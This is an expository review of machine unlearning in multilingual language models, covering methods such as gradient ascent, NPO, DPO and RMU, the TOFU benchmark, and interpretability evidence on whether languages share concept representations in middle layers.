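# Shared concept representations in multilingual language models, and where unlearning must act

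## What does it mean for a multilingual model to know a fact, and to unlearn it?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, while keeping the rest of what it learned. Much of the research concerns large language models, which learn to predict what comes next from huge collections of text, and most of that work is in English. But many of these models are multilingual and use a single set of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to answer questions in dozens of languages. A fact unlearned in English may therefore still appear in the model's French answers.

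In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, facts about fictional writers. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had supposedly won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The team then trained the model, on English text only, to stop giving the right answers about him. When they asked in English what awards he had received, the model made up a "Pearl of the Persia award", but when they asked in French, it named the Prix Goncourt.

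The case is not typical, because English unlearning also did a good deal of damage in French. On average, the probability that the model gave to the correct French answers fell from 0.96 to 0.24 (in English it fell from 0.98 to 0.00, after rounding). Even for this one writer, the outcome depended on the question. After English unlearning by the same method, the model answered "Paris" instead of "Kuwait City" when asked in French where he was born. The French answer about his prize may come from French training text rather than from anything the two languages share, since the team had taught the model these facts in ten languages, including French. It may also have been a lucky guess, since the Goncourt is a plausible answer to a question in French about a writer's prize.

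### From a question to an answer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, roughly thirty to forty in models of this size. Each layer updates every token's vector, using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

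The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens. The 0.96 and 0.24 above are averages of that adjusted figure.

In this first sense, a model knows a fact if it assigns the right answer a high probability when someone asks. In a second sense, which matters more for unlearning, a model knows a fact if its parameters hold the information in a form that somebody could recover, whether or not the model answers a particular question correctly. Before unlearning, a model usually knows a fact in both senses. Afterwards, it may fail to give the right answer even though the information is still recoverable, and ordinary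 question-answering tests would miss this because they measure only the first sense.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, summarise earlier studies of model internals that describe processing in three stages. Given the French question about Al-Kuwaiti's prize, the early layers, near the input, process the French words. The middle layers work on the meaning, something like "award received by this writer", in a form that the English question would also produce. The late layers, near the output, turn the result into French. The middle-layer representations, in which the same meaning looks similar whatever language it came in, make up the shared concept space. In one version of this account, the space lies closest to the language that dominated the training data, often English.

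This is a coarse hypothesis. The boundaries between the stages differ from model to model, and the evidence that different languages share a space in the middle layers needs separate examination. But the hypothesis makes predictions about unlearning. If every language reaches the fact through the shared space, then damaging the fact there should damage it in every language. A change confined to the late layers might block only the English wording, while one confined to the early layers might stop the English question from reaching the fact but leave the fact itself intact. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning offers a materially stronger guarantee if it alters the shared space.

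The Goncourt answer is consistent with a block near the input or the output. It is equally consistent with the model having stored the fact twice, once from English text and once from French, with no single shared fact to unlearn. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to control the language in which the model learns the fact separately from the languages used for unlearning and questioning. Xiang and colleagues did this in their experiments with English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

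### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Research on machine unlearning began with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with some exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still in dispute, and that deleting an entire model at one person's request would be an extreme version of it, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. Unlearning is meant to be a more proportionate response. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would prefer that a chatbot not repeat its contents.

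The other main motive for unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even then. This protection depends on how thoroughly the model forgets, and the knowledge must be irretrievable in every language an attacker can type.

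These motives differ in how much must be unlearned. A privacy request concerns one person and, usually, a handful of documents. A request to remove hazardous knowledge concerns a whole domain, and the people removing it cannot list every question someone might ask. Li and colleagues therefore look for methods that generalise from a limited sample of text.

### The ideal, and the cheaper substitutes

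The standard unlearning set-up divides the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. The ideal result is the model one would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

Retraining a large model usually costs too much. Bogen and colleagues also stress that retraining removes only documents, and a model can still produce the same content from what it learned from other documents. Their example is a model that might draw Spiderman even if it was never trained on a copyrighted picture of him. The problem is even clearer with translations. If a developer removes the English article about a person but keeps the French one, the retrained model will still know about the person. To cover a fact, a forget set must include it in every language in which the training data state it.

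Cheaper methods start from the trained model and adjust its parameters. The simplest is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run backwards. Training raises the probability of the answers in the data; gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain why this goes wrong in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The logarithm has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing the answer's probability down at full strength even after the answer has become improbable. In what they call catastrophic collapse, the model drifts further and further from where it started, loses its other abilities and ends up writing gibberish.

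Gradient difference adds a counterweight. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set}),$$

so that the model keeps practising what it should remember while it loses the rest. This is the method behind the Goncourt example.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different repair, negative preference optimization (NPO). It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

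$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

NPO's gradient on each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start $r = 1$, so the two gradients are equal. With $\beta = 1$, the setting that Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues use, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its original probability gets only about 18% of the gradient it would get under gradient ascent, and this share falls towards zero as the probability drops further. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

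If the ideal is a model that never saw the data, unlearning should lower the probability of the correct answer to that model's level, which may be above zero. In the Aya experiments, a model that had never learned about the forgotten writers still gave the correct English answers an average probability of 0.09, presumably because much of an answer just repeats the question. Gradient difference lowered this probability to 0.00, below that baseline, while NPO left it at 0.25. Falling below the baseline is also a fault, because a model that avoids the true answer more than an ignorant model would is still, in a way, reacting to it.

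Another family of methods trains the model to say "I don't know". In the version of Maini and colleagues, the model simply trains on the forget-set questions with one of about a hundred such replies in place of the true answer, alongside the retain set. Xiang and colleagues mainly use direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that developers otherwise use to fit models to human preferences. For each question it takes a preferred reply $y^+$ (here the "I don't know") and a rejected one $y^-$ (here the truth), and minimises

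$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the refusal gains on the truth. This tends to produce a model that declines politely and does not make up a Persian prize, which is better for users. Whether the model has lost the fact or only learned to decline is another matter.

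Gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training all look at the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) looks inside. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), it is among the most widely used unlearning methods. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

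where $h(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction that the experimenter draws once and then fixes, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. Whatever forget-set text comes in, the model learns to turn it into the same meaningless vector. Retain-set text has to keep the hidden states it had.

RMU therefore requires the user to choose a depth. Dang and colleagues target layer 7 of 32-layer models, fairly near the input, and update weights only in layers 5 to 7. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the set of updated layers independently. With output-based methods, training determines where the model changes, unless the experimenter freezes part of it.

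The direction in which a hidden state is pushed seems to matter little for forgetting. Dang and colleagues tried a variant that adds a chosen direction to the original hidden state. On the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, a random direction lowered a model's accuracy from 54.4% to 25.8%. A direction that represented "reply in French" lowered it to 26.1%, and the model wrote more French afterwards. Their explanation is that a strong enough signal of either kind overwhelms the hidden state and obscures the knowledge. This accounts for the model losing access to the knowledge, but gives little indication of whether the knowledge is gone.

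### TOFU

Knowledge and unlearning are hard to test on real facts, because nobody knows exactly which documents a model learned them from. The TOFU benchmark, short for "task of fictitious unlearning", avoids this problem by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each as 20 question-answer pairs, for 4,000 pairs in all. Their first, loosely worded prompt produced authors who were mostly born in the 1970s and whose book titles kept repeating words such as "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The team therefore specified each author's birthplace, year of birth, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and supplied title words from a list of real books.

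A researcher first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, that is, trains it a little further on this small dataset. The lesson takes easily. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, a score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Then comes the unlearning, on one of three forget splits:

| Split | Authors to forget | Question-answer pairs | Authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
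| 1% | 2 | 40 | 198 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 190 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 180 |

Because the facts arrive only through fine-tuning, the ideal is practical to build. A researcher can fine-tune the original model on the retained authors alone and use the resulting "retain model" for comparison. The figure of 0.09 above comes from such a model. The comparison is demanding. Even on the 1% split, Maini and colleagues could statistically distinguish the retain model from the models their four baseline methods produced. Scoring is also difficult, since a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

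TOFU is an English benchmark, so work on multilingual unlearning begins with translating it. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues translated it into nine other languages with Google Translate and had native speakers check samples. Xiang and colleagues translated it into four with a Gemini model. Both teams used the 1% split, whose forget set contains two people and forty facts, so odd results on a few questions can shift an average. Partly for this reason, Xiang and colleagues repeated their main measurements over five different forget sets.

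A bigger reservation is that the models, which were open and had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, learned the facts through a few passes of fine-tuning. Knowledge learned over months of training, from many texts in many languages, may be stored differently and may be harder to remove. Most experiments on unlearning across languages share this limitation.

### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can succeed by removing knowledge, so that nobody can recover it from the model, or by suppressing it, so that it remains in the model but the model does not express it.

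Bogen and colleagues use "removal" and "suppression" slightly differently. For them, removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on the parameters, and suppression keeps particular content out of the output. Retraining a model without the English article on a person would therefore count as removal, even if the model still knew all about that person from the French article. In this report, removal means that the model no longer has the knowledge, whichever document it came from, so that retraining would have removed nothing.

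Removal, defined this way, means that no possible attempt at recovery would succeed, so no experiment can fully establish it. Li and colleagues applied an early unlearning method of their own to models, then trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states. The classifiers picked the right answers to hazardous questions only slightly more often than chance. That is decent evidence against one kind of recovery, but a better classifier, further training or a change of language might still recover the knowledge. Suppression is easier to prove, because one successful recovery is enough. The French answer about the Prix Goncourt would be such a recovery, unless it was a lucky guess.

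The training objectives don't settle the question either. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO penalise the probability of certain answers to certain wordings of a question. DPO rewards the model for making a refusal more likely relative to the true answer. RMU penalises hidden states at one layer for forget-set text in whatever language the experimenter supplied. None of these losses includes a term for whether the fact can still be recovered another way, so a model can satisfy any of them by either removing the fact or suppressing it.

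## Do different languages share the same concepts in the middle layers?

The evidence for a shared concept space comes from experiments on a model's hidden states. Some researchers convert the states into words, some measure how close the states for two translations are, and some change the states and observe what the model writes. Only the last method can show that a state affects the answer. This matters for unlearning because damaging a representation that the model does not use would leave the knowledge in place.

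### Reading hidden states as words

The last step in a model, from hidden state to token probabilities, uses a matrix with one row per token. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step early, as if a middle layer were the last:

$$p_\ell(t) = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot h_\ell)}{\sum_s \exp(u_s \cdot h_\ell)}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ (after the model's usual rescaling) and $u_t$ is the matrix row for token $t$. This technique, called the logit lens, needs no further training and shows which words would score highest if the model made its prediction directly from layer $\ell$.

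Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to the Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" (flower), which the model should translate as 花. The team picked words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at every layer.

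In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readout up to layer 40 was close to random, spread over nearly the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70 it narrowed to a few candidates, and English words dominated, even though neither the French word nor the Chinese answer involves English. Chinese words dominated only in the last ten layers. The smaller models showed the same sequence, and all the models showed it on a fill-in-the-blank task too.

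It would be easy to conclude that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues hesitated, because English words accounted for little of what the hidden states contained. They measured how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the token vectors, compared with how closely those vectors line up with one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

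This "token energy" stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English. In most layers, therefore, the hidden state points mainly in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token. Those directions can carry other information, such as the context and the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the model's training data was English.

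The logit lens cannot settle this question by itself. It only ranks tokens, so it would still map a language-neutral state to the nearest word. With training text that is nine-tenths English, that word would probably be English. Random-looking readouts from the early layers are also weak evidence that meaning is absent there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out that intermediate states are not trained to be read through the final matrix, so the readouts can be badly calibrated, especially near the input. The paper treats the readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of cause.

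### English, or a neutral space near English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger reading. They had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model wrote the word itself. Mandarin is the clearest test because it shares no spellings with English. The share of Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared first ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four models, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual. Across the languages, the English equivalent often appeared first for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B it mostly did not for grammatical words such as the French "du" and "le".

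Schut and colleagues also argue from steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. For instance, one can push a text towards love by subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" and adding a multiple of the difference at some layer. They tried to make the models write about a given topic in a given language. Directions computed from English sentences worked better than directions computed from sentences in the language of the text. They reason that if the space were neutral between languages, directions from all languages should work about equally well.

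In an earlier experiment, however, English was about as effective for steering as the text's own language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered the tone of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3, using either the English words "good" and "bad" or their equivalents in the language of the text. The tasks differ, as Schut and colleagues counted a success only if a particular word appeared, while Wu and colleagues needed only a change of tone. English could also have an advantage within a language-neutral space if a model trained more on English forms cleaner representations from English sentences.

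Models with a different mix of training languages offer a better test. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, and found the reverse pattern, with the middle layers closer to Chinese when the model processed English. In BLOOM, which had a fairly balanced mix, no language stood out in the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Even so, BLOOM's hidden states for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most of all in the middle layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports a Japanese case in which the logit lens gave mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on in CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, but many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 and Swallow.

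So the middle layers lean towards whatever language dominated training, and translations can lie close together even when none did. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, took English away altogether. They trained a small 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then broke its internal activity down into features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and scored each feature by how evenly it responded across languages:

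$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language $l$. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores zero, and one that responds equally to every language gets the maximum. The average was low near the input, highest in layers 5 and 6, and low again near the output, just as in their models with 20% to 90% English. The model had only about 180 million parameters, but the result is hard to square with the idea that sharing requires English as a go-between.

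A shared space can still favor some languages over others. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models that had learned English together with one of eight other languages. The second language changed where English concepts lay in relation to one another, and on average the differences were largest in the middle layers. This suggests that all the languages in the training data shape the shared space, and that the language with the most text has the most influence.

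### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a target prompt and overwrites the state at a chosen place with the saved one:

$$h^{(j)}_{i}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{i'}(\text{source})$$

where $j$ is the layer and $i$ and $i'$ are token positions. The model then finishes the target run as usual. Since nothing else differs, any change in the answer comes from the copied state.

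Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used translation prompts like the one for "fleur". In their main example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state of the source prompt's last token at one layer into the target prompt and recorded the answer, repeating this for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2 7B. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer depended on the layer as follows.

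| Layer of the patch | Likeliest answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
| 17–31 | libro | book (source) | Italian (source) |

At the layers in the middle row, the last token's state already specifies Italian but not yet a word. The remaining layers take the concept from the French word earlier in the prompt, which the patch did not change, so the model writes the Italian word for "lemon". The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept.

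Two accounts fit this pattern. In the first, the model represents concepts and languages independently. It determines which language to answer in, identifies the concept, and finally puts the concept into words. In the second, the model always represents a concept together with a language, as something like "book-in-German", and applies a German-to-Italian routine to translate it. For ten languages, the model would need ten ways of putting concepts into words under the first account, but ninety translation routines under the second, one for each ordered pair.

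Both accounts also predict that the right patch should produce "book" in Chinese, which never appeared in the first experiment. To get this answer, Dumas and colleagues overwrote the state of the word to be translated, at a given layer and all later ones, instead of the state at the end of the prompt. The model then wrote the Chinese for "book" if the patch began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the end of the prompt no longer receives information from the word.

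To separate the accounts, the team averaged. They took five source prompts about the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and a different output language for each. They then patched in the mean of the five hidden states. If each state is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the mean is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

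and the concept comes through intact. If concept and language are entangled, the mean is a blend of five language-specific items that no translation routine fits, and the probability of the right answer should drop. In fact it rose. Averaging over several prompts in a single language pair brought no such rise, so the gain came from mixing languages. The team saw the same improvement in Llama-2 70B and in four other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size that most unlearning experiments use. The models could also write a definition of an averaged concept, about as well as when asked for one directly.

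This is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it does not show whether the shared concepts are English or language-neutral. If a model turned every input into English by the middle layers, the five states would all be versions of English "book", and their mean would work just as well. One of the five source prompts also contained the Chinese word for the concept, which might have helped the model answer in Chinese.

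Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. They used 398 nouns, compared with about 100 in earlier work, and required the whole word to be correct, not just its first token. Their main model, EuroLLM-1.7B, has saved copies from 26 points in its training. For most language pairs, the model produced the correct word for a patched concept about as often as in ordinary translation, or more often, even early in training.

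Dumas and colleagues also looked at why patching seemed to improve translation. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the unpatched model may translate it as "avocado". With a patch averaged over other languages, which have different words for the two meanings, the model outputs "attorney", the expected translation. In other cases, the patch stopped the model from copying a word unchanged into English, such as "tour" instead of "tower". Part of the measured improvement may therefore reflect a choice between word senses rather than a better representation of the concept. The finding that averaging does no harm still stands, and that finding is the evidence against entanglement.

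Körner and colleagues also patched in states from prompts that copy an English word. If everything passed through English, these states should have worked best. With Chinese or Russian as the output language, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. The comparison is slightly uneven because the average pools dozens of language pairs, but it doesn't support an English pivot.

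Körner and colleagues tested only single nouns. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts and note that they did not try any peculiar to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A fact about a particular writer's prize is more complicated than the concept of a book or a lemon, and these experiments do not show that a model stores it in the same way.

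### Shared features and model size

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a small computation rather than a single concept. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". To see how the model reached its answer, they trained a substitute for part of it, made of 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened or weakened which others.

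The model used many of the same features for all three prompts. Features for smallness and for opposites together activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected "big" or its equivalent. Of the 27 features the team had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language.

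The team then suppressed the features for opposites and switched on features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. In the synonym experiment, the team applied the new features at about six times their natural strength. The answer changed in all three languages at about four times natural strength.

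Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position in the dispute about English. The features are multilingual, but English is the default output. The features that promote "large" often act directly on the English word, whereas output in other languages depends more on additional features that indicate which language to use.

Anthropic also measured how many features are shared across many paragraphs and their translations. For each pair, the researchers listed the features active in each text at a given layer, then divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. They compared the result with the same figure for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, whose languages do not share a writing system.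 According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

Two models are too few to establish that sharing generally increases with model size. Harrasse and colleagues found something similar in small models. Their 4-layer model showed no rise in sharing in the middle layers, but it was also trained on different text from their 12-layer models. If sharing does increase with size, experiments on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters may understate how much unlearning in one language would carry over to others in a much larger model.

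Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on, and a crucial step in the example of opposites depends on that selection.

Training data matters as well as size. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) counted the concepts active for both an English sentence and its Mandarin translation, then subtracted the count for mismatched sentences. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, and larger in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) put a one-sentence summary in another language before each English training document. Concept patching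 showed stronger sharing in the resulting models than in models trained on the same summaries as separate documents. Because the training sentences were the same, the stronger sharing seems to come from placing the two languages side by side.

### Languages with little training data

Most of the experiments so far used languages with plenty of text, and sharing is weaker for languages with less. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) scored pairs of languages by how much they use the same neurons in the middle layers of Mistral, an open model. Chinese and Japanese scored 0.70, Chinese and English 0.48, and Chinese and Swahili 0.06. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that hidden states for Chinese and Russian were close to those for English, while those for Swahili were further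 away.

Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and Chinese does not, so script alone cannot explain this. The amount of training text is a more likely reason. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), two artificial languages became steadily less similar as one of them became rarer in the training data, and real languages with less presence online were also less similar to English. Körner and colleagues saw a related pattern in EuroLLM, where patching helped most when the model answered in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, matching the order of their shares in the training text.

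Similarity between languages does matter for grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions on sentence structure transfer better between languages with similar structure. Spanish and Italian may therefore share grammatical mechanisms as well as vocabulary and meanings.

Some of the weakness may arise before the text reaches the shared space. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, at every layer, features respond less strongly to languages with little or moderate training data, and that the gap is widest in the early layers. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, Arabic words often entered as small fragments, which the first layers recombined.

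More abstract properties seem to transfer better across languages. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained simple predictors to estimate a problem's difficulty from a hidden state. Predictors trained on one language worked well on others, including distant and low-resource ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they transferred best at around layer 16, whereas predictors tested on the language they were trained on did best near layer 30. This is consistent with languages sharing representations in the middle layers and diverging in later ones.

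### Does language disappear in the middle?

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, report that these features are present throughout the model. They ran the same European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, and computed an average hidden state for each language. At layer 8, in the middle, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. They also trained a classifier to tell about 200 languages apart. It scored 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every other layer.

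This rules out the idea that the middle layers discard the language. It is consistent with the independent account of Dumas and colleagues, in which each hidden state has a language part and a concept part, so a classifier can detect the language while the later layers use the concept. Martins and Dunn say that their results do not exclude shared concepts. Their finding is also consistent with that of Wu and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues tested whether an English sentence is closer to its Chinese translation than to another Chinese sentence. Both candidates are Chinese, so the language cancels out. Martins and Dunn tested whether a Portuguese sentence is closer to Portuguese in general than to Spanish in general, so their result depends on the language.

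*A theory of platonic representations in language models* offers a reason why the input language affects hidden states so strongly. Each layer adds to the hidden state and passes the rest along, so information about the input language carries forward from the early layers. When the analysis isolated what each layer added, the middle layers' additions looked more alike across languages than their full hidden states did. A middle-layer hidden state for an English question therefore contains a good deal of information specific to English, and an unlearning method that changes the whole state may change that information while leaving the shared part as it was.

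### What similarity measures miss

Many of these findings rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In language models, the hidden states of unrelated sentences often point in nearly the same direction. Suppose every state is the sum of a large vector common to all sentences, with squared length 9, and a part specific to the sentence, with squared length 1. If all these parts are at right angles to one another, two sentences that share no content still have a similarity of $9/(9+1) = 0.90$.

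Real models reach such values. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared unrelated questions and found average similarities above 0.90 in several Qwen models. It corrects for this by using the average similarity of unrelated pairs, $\mu$, as the zero point:

$$\text{corrected similarity} = \frac{\cos(h_1, h_2) - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

With a baseline of $\mu = 0.90$, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.50, and 0.90 becomes zero. Wu and colleagues subtract a similar baseline. The baseline differs between models and between layers, so a peak in raw similarity in the middle layers may partly reflect where hidden states crowd together. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) attributes failures of measures in this field to such crowding, known as anisotropy. One variant it examines subtracts the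 average hidden state before finding each state's nearest neighbours.

Other measures avoid the problem by comparing patterns of neighbours. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, took English sentences and their translations, and checked whether each sentence had the same nearest neighbours in both languages. Agreement was highest in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and of Aya-Expanse 8B, the model from the Goncourt example. But two languages could have the same pattern of neighbours in entirely separate regions of the hidden states.

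*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that separate models, each trained on only English, Chinese or French, arranged sentences in similar ways. These models share no parameters, so unlearning something in one could not affect the others. The similarity may arise simply because people write about the same world in every language.

Patching, steering and feature swaps are therefore stronger evidence than any degree of similarity. They show that a model can take a concept from one language and use it in another without any translation of the hidden state in between. But they mostly show what a model can do with a state that researchers have inserted. They don't establish whether the model depends on the shared concept in ordinary use, since it might also have a route that serves one language alone. Lindsey and colleagues come closest to testing this,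 because they suppressed the original features as well as adding new ones, though at several times natural strength. Their example was the opposite of "small", which appears many times in any language's training text. A fact that appeared in only one language during training may have a much weaker connection to whatever the languages share.

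## How does a question in one language reach a fact learned in another?

A model can represent a writer similarly in two languages but be able to name the prize she won in only one of them. The concept of a lemon appears in every language's training text, so a model has many chances to learn that the different words for it mean the same thing. A fact links concepts, and the training text may state that link in only one language. The model may or may not be able to recall the fact when asked in another.

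Models often fail to give a fact in one language even when they have it in another. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found this in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, which tested models in 13 languages on 10,000 facts about countries. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, within each language, a model recalled facts better the more often they occurred in its training text. In Russian, recall was almost perfect for facts that occurred more than a thousand times. This fits the idea that a model has to learn a fact separately in each language, but it is weak evidence, because a fact that is common in Russian text is probably common in other languages too.

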